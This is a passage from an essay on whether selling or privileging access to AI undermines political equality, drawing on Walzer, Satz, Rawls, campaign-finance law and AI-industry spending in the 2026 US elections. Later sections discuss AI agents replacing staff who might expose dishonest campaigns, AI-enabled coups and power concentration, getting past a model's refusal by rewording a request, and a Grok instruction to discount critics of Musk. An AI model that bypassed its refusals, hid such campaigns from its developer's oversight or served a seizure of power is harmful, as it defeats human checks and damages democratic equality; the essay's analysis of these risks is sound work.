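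Judith Andre's paper *Blocked Exchanges: A Taxonomy* (1992) helps explain why the two approaches are easy to confuse. She argues that the items on Walzer's list are there for different reasons. Some things, such as other human beings, nobody should own at all. Others, such as votes, belong to a person but shouldn't pass to anyone else, even as a gift. Love is on the list because money can't buy it, since whatever the buyer gets is something else.

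Agmon (2024) makes a related distinction in *The moral limits of what, exactly?* He complains that philosophers use "the market" to mean four different things: transferring a good at all, exchanging it for something else, trading it within a system of prices and competition, and moving it from public to private hands. The table applies his categories to AI.

| What someone objects to | An example with AI | A remedy that fits |
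|---|---|---|
| Any transfer, even a free one | A developer lends one party a thousand agents | A limit on political use, whoever pays |
| Exchange for payment | A citizen charges a company for letting its agent send letters in her name | A ban on payment for such letters |
| Market prices | An auction sends most of the compute to rich bidders | Rations or fixed prices |
| Private provision | A company decides which hospitals get a model | Public compute, or a duty to serve |

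The first row matters most for politics. The party in the example has not bought anything, so a law against buying political influence with AI would not apply to it, and the other party would still be at the same disadvantage.

Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, thinks Walzer is wrong to sort goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. AI shows one difficulty with this classification. A court that gives every defendant free help from an AI agent still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, and it has to decide whether another hour for one defendant is worth more than an hour for the next. The principle that justice is not for sale rules out charging defendants but doesn't settle how much AI the court should provide. Waldron also wants people to re-examine the meanings of goods, which they will have to do with AI anyway because it is so new.

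### Weak agency, vulnerability and equal standing

The philosopher Debra Satz avoids the dispute about meanings in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). In the chapter *Noxious Markets*, she discusses the trade in diamonds that fund civil wars. People find it abhorrent because the wars kill thousands and the victims have no say in the trade, not because of what diamonds mean.

Satz examines two features of the people in a market and two kinds of harm the market can cause. The people may have weak agency, meaning they don't understand what they are agreeing to or depend on someone else to act for them. One side may be so vulnerable that it would accept almost any terms. The market may cause extreme harm to individuals, such as destitution, or to society, such as damage to the conditions people need to deal with each other as equals. Any of these can justify intervention, though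 Satz doesn't think a ban is always the right one.

A bookkeeper who pays $20 a month for AI help with receipts has none of these problems. She knows roughly what she is getting, she can cancel, and her purchase harms nobody else. Satz therefore gives no reason to object to selling access to AI as such.

Vulnerability could become a problem if people came to depend on AI from two or three suppliers. Satz describes a famine in Bangladesh in which the price of rice rose beyond what the poor could pay. Rich households were safe because their tenants paid them rent in rice. A dynamic auction for compute could have a similar but much milder effect. A sudden price rise would hardly affect firms with their own chips, but a shopkeeper who needed an AI agent to deal with her suppliers would have to pay it. She would be even worse off if the government banned the sale of compute, so a price cap or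 a guaranteed minimum of access is the better remedy.

Satz treats harm to people's standing as equal citizens as a special case, because citizens in a democracy make laws together as well as dealing with one another as equals. She recalls James Tobin's remark that any good second-year graduate student in economics could prove that a trade in votes benefits both buyers and sellers. Democracy still depends on banning that trade. She also worries about markets in information that leave out other points of view on a pressing political issue, even when nobody is seriously harmed.

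Suppose a party buys a thousand AI agents to talk to undecided voters, who don't know who is paying for the conversation. The voters have weak agency, because they lack information they need to judge what they hear, and the other parties' supporters may lose some of their equal say. Both are reasons to regulate this use. But Satz looks for extreme harm to society, which is a high standard for a campaign that moves a few thousand votes. Her argument is strongest if such purchases become so common that candidates without them have no real chance.

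### When payment changes what people get

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) begins with the different ways people value things, such as using a hammer, admiring a painting, respecting a colleague or loving a friend. Markets suit things that people properly value as useful. A buyer doesn't have to give reasons, can keep the benefit to herself and can go elsewhere if she is dissatisfied. In democratic politics, by contrast, citizens owe one another reasons and have to live with a common result.

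Selling access to a model is acceptable by this standard as long as the model is only a tool. If AI systems turned out to have interests that deserve respect, Anderson's argument would apply to the sale itself. Some political uses would be wrong even if everyone had equal access. For example, a town might replace its public meeting with an automated auction in which every resident's agent gets the same number of tokens to bid for road repairs, parks and school places. The result might reflect the residents' wishes quite accurately, but none of them would have had to explain to a neighbour why her street should wait another year for repairs.

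Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, asks in *The Moral Limits of Markets* whether there are things that nobody should buy or sell. His book *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) separates two objections, as City Ethics' *Summer Reading* explains. One is about inequality and the other about corruption, by which he means that buying or selling a thing can degrade it. In one of his examples, lobbyists pay people to queue for seats at congressional hearings. The inequality objection would be that ordinary citizens can't afford to do the same, and the corruption objection would be that a seat at a hearing shouldn't be for sale even if everybody could afford one.

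The second objection also applies to letters to Congress. Suppose every citizen has an equally good agent, and each agent sends a thousand letters on its owner's behalf. Nobody has an unfair advantage, but the letters are almost useless to a representative who wants to know what people care about, because a letter no longer shows that somebody took the trouble to write it.

This argument applies to some uses of AI, not to selling it. It also needs care, because an immigrant who uses AI to put her own complaint into good English makes her letter more informative. The harm comes from letters that express views nobody took the trouble to form, and an official may not be able to tell the two kinds of letter apart.

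### If it may be free, may it be for sale?

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject most of this in *Markets without Limits* (2016). They argue that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. For example, they say selling child pornography is wrong because having it is wrong, not because of the payment. In reply to Anderson and Sandel, they argue that convention largely determines what a payment expresses, and that a society should revise a convention that stops people from making useful trades.

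This is a good argument against banning the sale of AI access. Anthropic gave Glasswing's partners free use of its model, and if that was permissible, it is hard to see why charging them would be wrong in itself. Charging can change who gets the model, since the extortion gang could outbid the hospital, but Brennan and Jaworski can reply that giving the gang free access would be just as bad.

The same principle does not justify political uses that would be wrong even without payment. If a developer should not lend a thousand agents to one party during an election, it should not rent them to that party either. The advantage would then be wrong for a reason unrelated to the price, and that reason still needs to be identified.

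Votes are a harder case for Brennan and Jaworski. A woman may vote for a candidate because her friend asks her to, so by their principle she may also do it for $50. Agmon notes that some objections to selling votes are objections to transferring them, which would also rule out giving them away. That doesn't quite answer Brennan and Jaworski, because the woman casts the vote herself rather than transferring it. A better answer is that favours between friends have little effect on an election, whereas a market in votes would let the richest buyer decide it. This objection is to the large-scale effects of a market, so someone could accept it and still agree with Brennan and Jaworski that the payment isn't wrong in itself.

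### When a technology company enters another sphere

The philosopher Tamar Sharon has applied Walzer's theory to technology companies. Her paper *Blind-sided by Privacy?* (2021) is about the software that Apple and Google developed together in 2020 to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The software kept records of contacts on people's phones rather than in a central database, and many privacy experts approved. France and Britain wanted central databases, but Apple would not lift the technical limits that made such apps work badly on iPhones. Britain switched to the companies' design in June.

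The software was free, and it protected privacy well. Sharon objects that two companies had turned their success in making phones into power over public health policy, which should have belonged to elected governments and health experts. She calls this a sphere transgression. She and Raphaël Gellert extend the argument to sectors such as education in *Regulating Big Tech Expansionism?* (2023). They warn that the public may get too little in return for what it gives the companies, and that schools and hospitals may change to suit the companies' interests and become dependent on them. Sharon and Gellert think European rules on data protection and fair competition don't address these dangers, partly because a school needs protection from market thinking more than it needs a larger choice of suppliers.

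Buying from a technology company isn't always a transgression. A school that buys an AI tutor and decides what it teaches is in much the same position as one that buys textbooks. The relationship changes if the school comes to depend on the tutor and the developer decides what the children learn. Walzer gives the example of George Pullman, a maker of railway carriages who built a town around his factory near Chicago and tried to control his workers' lives there. Walzer argues that owning the houses didn't give Pullman the right to govern the people in them.

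An AI developer could do something similar in politics without selling anything. It could use its own unreleased model to draft amendments to an AI bill, predict how each legislator would respond and prepare a different argument for each. A rule that applied only to customers would still let the developer do this months before its opponents had a model as good.

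## How money becomes political influence, and why that may be unjust

Companies and rich people influenced legislation long before they had AI, mostly by spending money. Many political philosophers think a democracy should limit this. Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A democracy owes its citizens equal opportunities for political influence.
2. Wealthy citizens have greater opportunities than others.
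3. Wealth does not entitle anyone to greater opportunities.
4. A democracy should therefore limit the conversion of wealth into political influence.

Unlike Walzer's theory, this argument doesn't require people to agree about what each good is for.

### Why chances of influence should be equal

In his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls gave the best-known defence of equal opportunities for influence. He was answering an old socialist objection that equal rights mean little when the rich can steer legislation. He distinguished a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. A cleaner and a banker have the same freedom to travel, but it is worth more to the banker, who can afford the fares. Rawls accepted this inequality for most liberties, provided that the economy gives the poorest people as much as it can. He made an exception for the political liberties, such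 as the right to vote and to run for office, which he thought should be worth roughly the same to everyone. Equally gifted and motivated citizens would then have about the same chance of influencing policy or winning office, whatever their class. He called this the fair value of the political liberties.

Politics is a special case partly because it has what Rawls called limited space. Suppose a town council sets aside an hour to hear the public on a new road, and sells the speaking time. A property company that buys 50 minutes leaves ten for everybody else. Voters' attention and legislators' time are limited too, which makes political influence largely a positional good. By contrast, a rich man who builds a cathedral doesn't stop his neighbours from praying as they like. Rawls also thought politics was special because legislation shapes the rest of society, including how much wealth people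 can accumulate. He did not think politics was the best way to spend a life, and he expected most people to care more about other things. Edmundson complains in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) that Rawls never set out his reasoning clearly, and reconstructs it from two strands.

Joshua Cohen, in *Money, Politics, and Political Equality* (2001), also defends equal opportunity for influence, which is different from equal influence. Someone who has less influence because they ignore politics or propose a foolish plan has no complaint. Farrell (2009), in *Liberals and Campaign Finance Regulation*, quotes a later essay in which Cohen writes that "chances for influence should not depend so much on resources". Harry Brighouse, in *Egalitarianism and Equal Availability of Political Influence* (1996), similarly argues that political influence should be equally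 available to everyone, which requires insulating politics from inequalities of income and wealth. A government could do that without making incomes equal.

Wealth is a poor measure of a person's stake in a political decision. Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stakes, and a rich person might claim a larger say because she pays more tax or has more to lose. But a tax that costs an investor $1 million may change nothing in his life, while a benefit cut of $5,000 could leave a disabled woman without her home. Wealth is not a reliable sign of good judgement either. Some people inherit it, and someone who made a fortune by understanding energy markets can show that knowledge by explaining them.

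Even if all three premises are true, a limit on political spending still has to work without doing too much damage to free speech. In *Equal Political Liberties*, Freiman shares the aim of political equality but warns that reformers who ignore evidence about how institutions work in practice could make influence less equal.

### Eloquence, free time and free speech

Unequal influence has sources besides money. *Neutral Principles* (McGinnis, 2016) points out that a few people are articulate or famous, others work for the media or universities, and some care far more about a cause than most people do. A limit on spending leaves these advantages in place, so a retired professor with a newspaper column would gain influence relative to a shopkeeper who has no time to write but could otherwise pay for an advertisement.

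Rawls can accept unequal influence that comes from eloquence or enthusiasm, because he compares only people who are equally gifted and motivated. An eloquent speaker also has to convince her listeners. Unequal free time is harder to dismiss. A retired man with 60 free hours a week has six times as many as a nurse with ten, and he may owe them to a good pension. But differences in money can be far larger. The technology billionaire Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 US elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which is over two million times a donation of $200. Fame seems no better than wealth as a ground for extra influence, so McGinnis is right that a limit on money would leave some unfairness, but that is a weak reason to leave the largest inequality alone.

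Dworkin doubted that equal influence was worth pursuing. In *What is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality* (1987), he distinguished impact, the difference a person makes by voting, from influence, the difference she makes by persuading others. He thought citizens should have equal impact, but that equal influence would require people who care about politics to hold back in case they persuaded too many of their neighbours. If a Rockefeller has more influence because he is rich, Dworkin thought the injustice might lie in his wealth rather than his influence.

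This objection is stronger against equal influence than against the equal opportunity that Rawls and Cohen defend, which doesn't require anyone to hold back an argument. A government that can't make the distribution of wealth fair may still be able to limit wealth's effect on politics. By 1996, Dworkin was writing in The New York Review of Books that the power of money in American politics had become a disaster and that candidates were trapped in a fund-raising arms race.

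The US Supreme Court rejected the equality argument for a different reason in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). After the Watergate scandal, Congress had capped donations to candidates and spending on campaigns. The Court upheld the donation caps but struck down the spending caps, reasoning that reaching a large audience costs money, so a cap on spending reduces how much people can say. The law let a private citizen spend only $1,000 a year for or against a particular candidate, when a full-page advertisement in one city newspaper cost almost seven times as much, yet the newspaper's owner could print as many editorials as he liked. The Court said that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", which protects free speech.

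In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court extended this reasoning to corporations and unions. The Richmond Fed explains that the law had barred them from paying for advertisements for or against a candidate, even without contact with the campaign. The case began with a film critical of Hillary Clinton, and at the first hearing the government's lawyer conceded that the law could in principle cover a book. The majority held that independent spending does not corrupt candidates. It also overruled an earlier decision that had let states limit the distorting effect of corporate wealth.

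Another good argument for these rulings is that incumbent legislators write the spending limits, and a low limit hurts an unknown challenger more than a politician whose name voters already recognise.

Rawls called *Buckley* "profoundly dismaying". The same Court had required electoral districts of equal population so that each citizen would have an equally effective voice, and he saw no reason why Congress couldn't limit money in politics for the same purpose. He accepted such limits only if they ignored the content of speech and put no undue burden on any group. He would also reject a limit if a much milder rule would clearly work as well. He thought a ban on large donations could meet these conditions, but a ban on speeches in some public places might not, because poor groups often have no other way to be heard. Cohen objects that the Court treated citizens mainly as an audience, which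 benefits from more speech, when they also want a fair chance to speak.

### How money gets results

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would give warehouse workers longer breaks. The workers support it, and a company with 40 warehouses opposes it. Christiano (2012), in *Money in Politics*, distinguishes four ways money can affect such a decision. It can buy legislators' votes, determine which issues and candidates get attention, shape the opinions of voters and legislators, or give its owners power that doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

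The company could start by funding candidates who oppose the bill. Winning candidates usually outspend losers, but that doesn't prove money wins elections, because donors like to back likely winners. According to Econlib's *Campaign Finance*, an older overview, most systematic studies find that extra spending has no effect on a candidate's success. Steven Levitt (1994) compared US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that differences in their talent would largely cancel out. He found that an extra $100,000 raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

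These studies include only people who managed to run, so they leave out, for example, a warehouse worker who can't raise the first $100,000. La Raja (2020), in *Money Is the Gatekeeper of Politics*, argues that people worry too much about corporations dominating elections and too little about how money sets the terms of debate.

Donations also help people get meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment with a liberal organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All these members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to some offices, chosen at random. It told the others only that the visitors were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff made time for the visitors in 12.5% of the offices that knew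 about the donations and 2.4% of those that didn't. Because the offices were chosen at random, the mention of donations probably caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain because only about a dozen offices granted these meetings. Kalla and Broockman also did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

The warehouse company would probably spend more on lobbyists than on candidates. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft amendments and political intelligence. Lobbyists rarely need to bribe anyone. A legislator with three assistants may be glad to have a 60-page study of what longer breaks would cost. But if the workers can't afford a study of injuries, the legislator will learn much more about costs than about injuries, even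 if the cost study is accurate.

The company's owner could also buy a television channel. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had introduced the conservative channel by 2000 with similar towns where they had not yet done so. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. The effect is small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

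If all this fails, the company can threaten to move its warehouses to another state. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments defer to business because they depend on it for jobs and investment. The company may not even have to make the threat, since legislators can foresee the closures and drop the bill. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) claims that banning private donations and restricting lobbying would largely cut the link between wealth and influence over policy, and cites Sweden as a country where money buys much less influence than in the United States. Such laws would stop the company's donations but not its threat to leave. The company may also honestly expect the warehouses to lose money under the bill, in which case legislators need to hear that.

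### Do the rich get the policies they want?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure the combined effect of all these channels in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each one, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the affluent, meaning those at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which interest groups took sides. A change happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. After controlling for the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, they found that the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether a change happened.

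Some journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, which goes too far. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir concluded from simulations that the method tends to underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. The two groups' views are so similar that their effects are hard to separate. He also pointed out that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the affluent got the outcome they wanted on 53% of these.

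Peter Enns raises another problem in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Suppose 70% of middle-income people and 60% of the rich support a road programme, while 40% of middle-income people and 30% of the rich support a tax cut. The groups differ by ten points on each proposal, but both favour the roads more, so a government that listened only to the rich would still build the roads before it cut the tax. Enns found that support from the two groups usually rises and falls together, even on issues where the gap between them is large. People on middle incomes may therefore get much of what they want even if the government ignores them.

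Gilens replied that democracy by coincidence is not enough. He is right if citizens are owed opportunities for influence and not just policies they like, because citizens who happen to want the same policies as the people who decide them still have no control over those decisions.

If money could buy policy reliably, companies would probably spend much more on politics than they do. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reports that candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending about $2 trillion a year. Few corporate political committees gave candidates the legal maximum. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress, roughly three-quarters of which found no significant effect or one in the wrong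 direction. Most campaign money came from individuals, who, the paper argues, donate mainly because they like taking part in politics.

This is strong evidence against the idea that donors routinely buy votes in Congress. It is weaker evidence about what happens before a vote, when a committee chair can quietly drop a clause, and it predates the large independent spending that followed *Citizens United*. The research supports a modest version of the claim that wealth brings greater opportunities for influence. Donations help people get meetings, and money pays for the research they bring with them, but nobody knows how often this changes a law. Unless the meetings make no difference, the modest version may be enough for Rawls's argument, which is about people's chances of influence.

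### What the law can limit

Governments use four main tools to limit the influence of money on elections. The table shows how each works under US federal law.

| Tool | What it does | US law in 2026 | A common way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution limits | Cap what a donor may give a candidate | An individual may give $3,500 per election | Give to a group that spends independently |
| Disclosure | Tells the public who gave what | Covers candidates, parties and super PACs | Give to a non-profit that keeps donors' names private |
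| Spending caps | Limit how much a campaign may spend | Unconstitutional unless candidates agree to them | Let outside groups spend instead |
| Public funding | Gives candidates taxpayers' money | Legal if candidates may refuse it | Refuse it and raise more privately |

Super PACs are committees that may take unlimited donations and spend them on elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. A federal appeals court permitted them a few months after *Citizens United*. Britain and Canada cap election spending, but American legislators can't impose such caps to make political influence more equal. New America's *Political Opportunity* (2015) notes that US courts have accepted limits on donations only to prevent corruption.

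On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed even that justification in *NRSC v. FEC*, a case that a Republican campaign committee had brought against the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance laws. The Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), campaign finance laws may now target only one kind of corruption, the exchange of money for an official act. The Court rejected "undue influence" as a reason for limits, so Congress can't justify a limit by citing the kind of advantage that Kalla and Broockman measured.

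OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) reported that the Democratic Party's lawyers had warned that a donor could bribe a candidate by giving to the party, and had called the potential for corruption "obvious". The Court's majority answered that other rules already deal with this. A gift to the party that is earmarked for a candidate counts towards the donor's limit on gifts to that candidate, and parties must disclose their donors. Limits on what an individual may give a candidate or party also still apply, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

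The election-law scholar Richard Hasen thinks the Court is asking the wrong question. He would allow limits that promote political equality if they don't suppress too much speech or competition, according to The New Rambler's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*. The Court's current majority is very unlikely to agree.

### Blocked money and other routes

Even limits that survive in court may not work. *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999) compares political money to water, which has to go somewhere. If money is as powerful as reformers believe, people who want power will keep finding legal ways to spend money on politics. Issacharoff and Karlan think *Buckley* made things worse by letting candidates spend without limit while restricting what each donor could give. Without contribution limits, a candidate who wanted $10 million could ask ten rich friends for $1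 million each. If each donor may give only $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, she needs at least 1,429 donors and must spend much of her time asking for money. Her rich friends can still pay for their own advertisements, which neither she nor her party controls.

The comparison with water is only partly right. A donor who pays for his own advertisement may get less gratitude than he would for a cheque, and he may waste money on a message that doesn't suit the campaign. The limit has helped if each dollar buys less influence, even if total spending stays the same.

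The end of the limits on party spending may bring some money back to the parties. But Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect super PACs and political non-profits to remain popular, and expect more use of joint fundraising committees, through which candidates and parties raise money together.

The advantage of public funding is that it gives people more to spend instead of trying to block private money. The presidential version has largely failed, because candidates can raise more on their own. Barack Obama refused it for the general election in 2008, and small donors supplied 48% of his money. Some reformers welcomed small donations as a better way to reduce the influence of the rich. Farrell was less impressed, because he suspected most small donors were middle class. He cited the political scientist Larry Bartels, who found that US senators responded strongly to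 the rich, somewhat to the middle class and not detectably to the poorest third.

Vouchers address Farrell's worry. Since 2017, Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office, so people who can't spare $100 for politics can still donate. Arizona's more ambitious scheme gave extra public money to candidates whose opponents outspent them, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2011.

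### AI companies in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors used several of these routes in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, supports candidates who want light federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network also has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

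The rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Its group Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind the state's AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. An individual could give him at most $3,500 for that election, but the limit doesn't apply to independent spending. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", although the network on his side spent nearly twice as much as the one against him.

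Voters couldn't always tell what the money was for. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes a Leading the Future advertisement for a Republican candidate in Texas that called him a Trump conservative and praised investment in American technology but never directly mentioned AI. FEC records show who paid for such an advertisement, but a voter who sees it on television has little reason to check them.

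After the November election, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million and that ten of its 17 candidates had won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that its money was more effective. It lost some of its riskier bets, including more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

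Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to build good relations with people who will be in Congress anyway than as a way to change who wins. By late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS.

The money may also have been meant to warn other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, argued that Leading the Future was trying to intimidate legislators into leaving AI companies alone, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A count of wins and losses would not include a legislator who dropped an AI bill after watching Bores lose. But if intimidation was the aim, it may have backfired, since several Democrats promised after the election to investigate technology companies.

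The two networks disagreed about regulation, but both promoted AI and relied largely on technology money. In the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Those voters could choose between candidates, but they had no network of comparable size to influence which candidates and AI policies got attention.

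## How AI capability differs from money

A sceptic might say that AI raises no new problem for political equality. A campaign that spends $110,000 on a thousand agents could have spent that money on television advertisements, pollsters or consultants instead. If everyone can buy the same agents at the same price, a campaign can only get more AI by spending more money, so a country that limits political money would already have dealt with political AI.

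AI does resemble money in one important way, since both help people carry out almost any plan of life. Rawls counted income and wealth as primary goods for this reason, and Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency that would treat access to AI agents as one too.

The sceptic is largely right about AI on open sale. Suppose two candidates may each spend $1 million, and both can buy any model at its listed price. As AI gets cheaper, $1 million buys more campaigning every year, so the cap does less to limit the total amount of campaigning. But it still limits both candidates to the same amount.

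The objection fails when a model is not for sale. No candidate could have bought Mythos Preview in April 2026, and developers have other models they have not released to anyone. Suppose a friend at a developer lets one of the two candidates use such a model, and it does twice as much useful work per hour as the best public one. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the useful work, as in the eviction case, her chance rises from 50% to 67%. Her rival could restore the balance by buying twice as many hours, but the spending cap forbids it. A spending cap can therefore make an advantage in access harder to overcome.

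Access that is not for sale doesn't always favour the rich. Volunteers who maintain important software might pass a developer's vetting when a billionaire would not. But people might also get a model through friends, a job or political connections, and measuring their wealth would not reveal that advantage.

Privileged access also differs from money in what its holder can do with it. Some of these differences make access easier to convert into political influence, and others make it harder.

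### Agents can replace people who might refuse

Money affects politics only when somebody accepts it. A rich person who wants to flood a public consultation with letters from invented citizens has to hire people to write them, and any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. In 2018, Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed that it had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Officials can also refuse orders. In 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor, the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry it out. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals helped turn the public against Nixon.

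AI can do much of this work without the people. Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents are delegates rather than tools. A word processor helps a lobbyist write faster, but she still decides whom to write to and what to say. If she tells an agent to get a clause removed from a bill, it could identify the important legislators, study their records and draft a different argument for each. Sharp and colleagues add that agents may negotiate directly with the other side's agents, faster than people can follow, so a difference in the agents' quality could decide the result.

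Suppose a dishonest influence campaign needs 200 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If agents do most of the work and only ten employees know about the campaign, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real employees don't decide independently, because one person's complaint may encourage others, but a secret is still safer with ten people than with 200. Replacing staff with agents therefore makes it easier to turn bought access into political power, especially through projects that many employees would find shameful. An honest campaign also gains cheap labour, but it benefits less from the secrecy because it has less to hide.

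*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the most extreme case, an illegal seizure of government. Anyone attempting one has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and enough of them might refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced them, this check would disappear. The paper also warns that senior people in an AI company or a government could keep the best models for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup.

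Less dramatic kinds of power depend on cooperation too. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state rely on generals and senior officials, and company leaders rely on boards and executives, who may turn against them. Ordinary people have some leverage because employers, armies and governments need their work. All these people would have less leverage if AI could replace them.

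But a coup of this kind is possible only if a government has already handed much of its army and administration to AI. Lobbying is different because agents can write the letters, but legislators and voters still make the decisions. They can refuse, although they may not know who is trying to persuade them.

AI agents can also refuse. Developers train models to decline some harmful requests and add filters that block others. But copies of one model are likely to respond to a request in much the same way, whereas 200 employees would each decide for themselves. So if the model refuses to invent citizens, the rich man has no workforce, but he may have a thousand workers if he finds a wording that it accepts.

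The developer might also notice what he is doing. If it had a 50% chance of catching the campaign with ten employees, the campaign would stay secret about 45% of the time, still more than three times as often as the campaign with 200. The developer would have to catch about 85% of such campaigns for them to be exposed as often as campaigns with 200 employees.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it to hand over that power, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. This risk would be serious for a dictator and much smaller for a donor using AI agents to run a letter-writing campaign. But if the donor keeps a few people to supervise the agents, they could still reveal the campaign to others.

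### A supplier can take access back

A customer who uses an AI model over the internet depends on the developer to keep running it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, even the National Security Agency lost access. Money is harder to take away. A donor who gives a candidate $3,500 can't take it back if the candidate changes her position on taxes, and democratic governments usually need a legal reason to freeze a bank account.

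The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* explains that a government can't recall chips that have already reached another country, but it can have that country's online access to AI cut off. That possibility alone gives the government power. The article compares AI with Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, which Ukraine's army depends on. Musk has said that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned the network off, and the United States has reportedly used this dependence as leverage in negotiations. Most AI customers are less vulnerable than an army at war because they can switch to a competitor with a similar model, but customers with truly privileged access have no similar model to switch to.

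A supplier can also watch how customers use a model, or change how it behaves. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, uses the term "algorithmic intermediaries" for search engines, social networks, chatbots and other systems that connect people. Unlike a cable, these systems can monitor what passes through them and intervene as it happens. An AI developer could similarly read a campaign's plans, or make its model argue a little less well for a cause the developer opposes.

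In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company, found an instruction for it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Users found the instruction because they could get Grok to display it. A change to the model's weights would have been much harder to detect.

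Meta promises that if people choose the strongest privacy options, nobody else will be able to access what they share with its personal agents. That would stop a supplier from reading a campaign's plans, but the supplier could still withdraw the agent or change its model.

Customers can't safely use a hosted model against its developer's interests, which makes it harder for them to turn bought access into political power. The developer can stop a fraudulent campaign halfway through, but it can stop an honest one just as easily, and this increases its own political power.

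### Advice leaves fewer public records than donations

Money leaves records at banks, and election law makes some of these public. A US campaign has to report each supplier it pays more than $200 and briefly describe what it paid for. If it reported paying $50,000 for an AI subscription, its opponents would know the amount but not whether the AI had corrected spelling or planned the whole campaign.

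A gift of advice might leave no public record, because US law doesn't count a volunteer's unpaid work as a donation. A supporter with access to an unreleased model could ask it for a campaign strategy and pass the best ideas on to a candidate. Even if the law did count this as a donation, officials would have trouble valuing it. They normally value gifts in kind, such as free office space, at market price, and an unreleased model has no market price.

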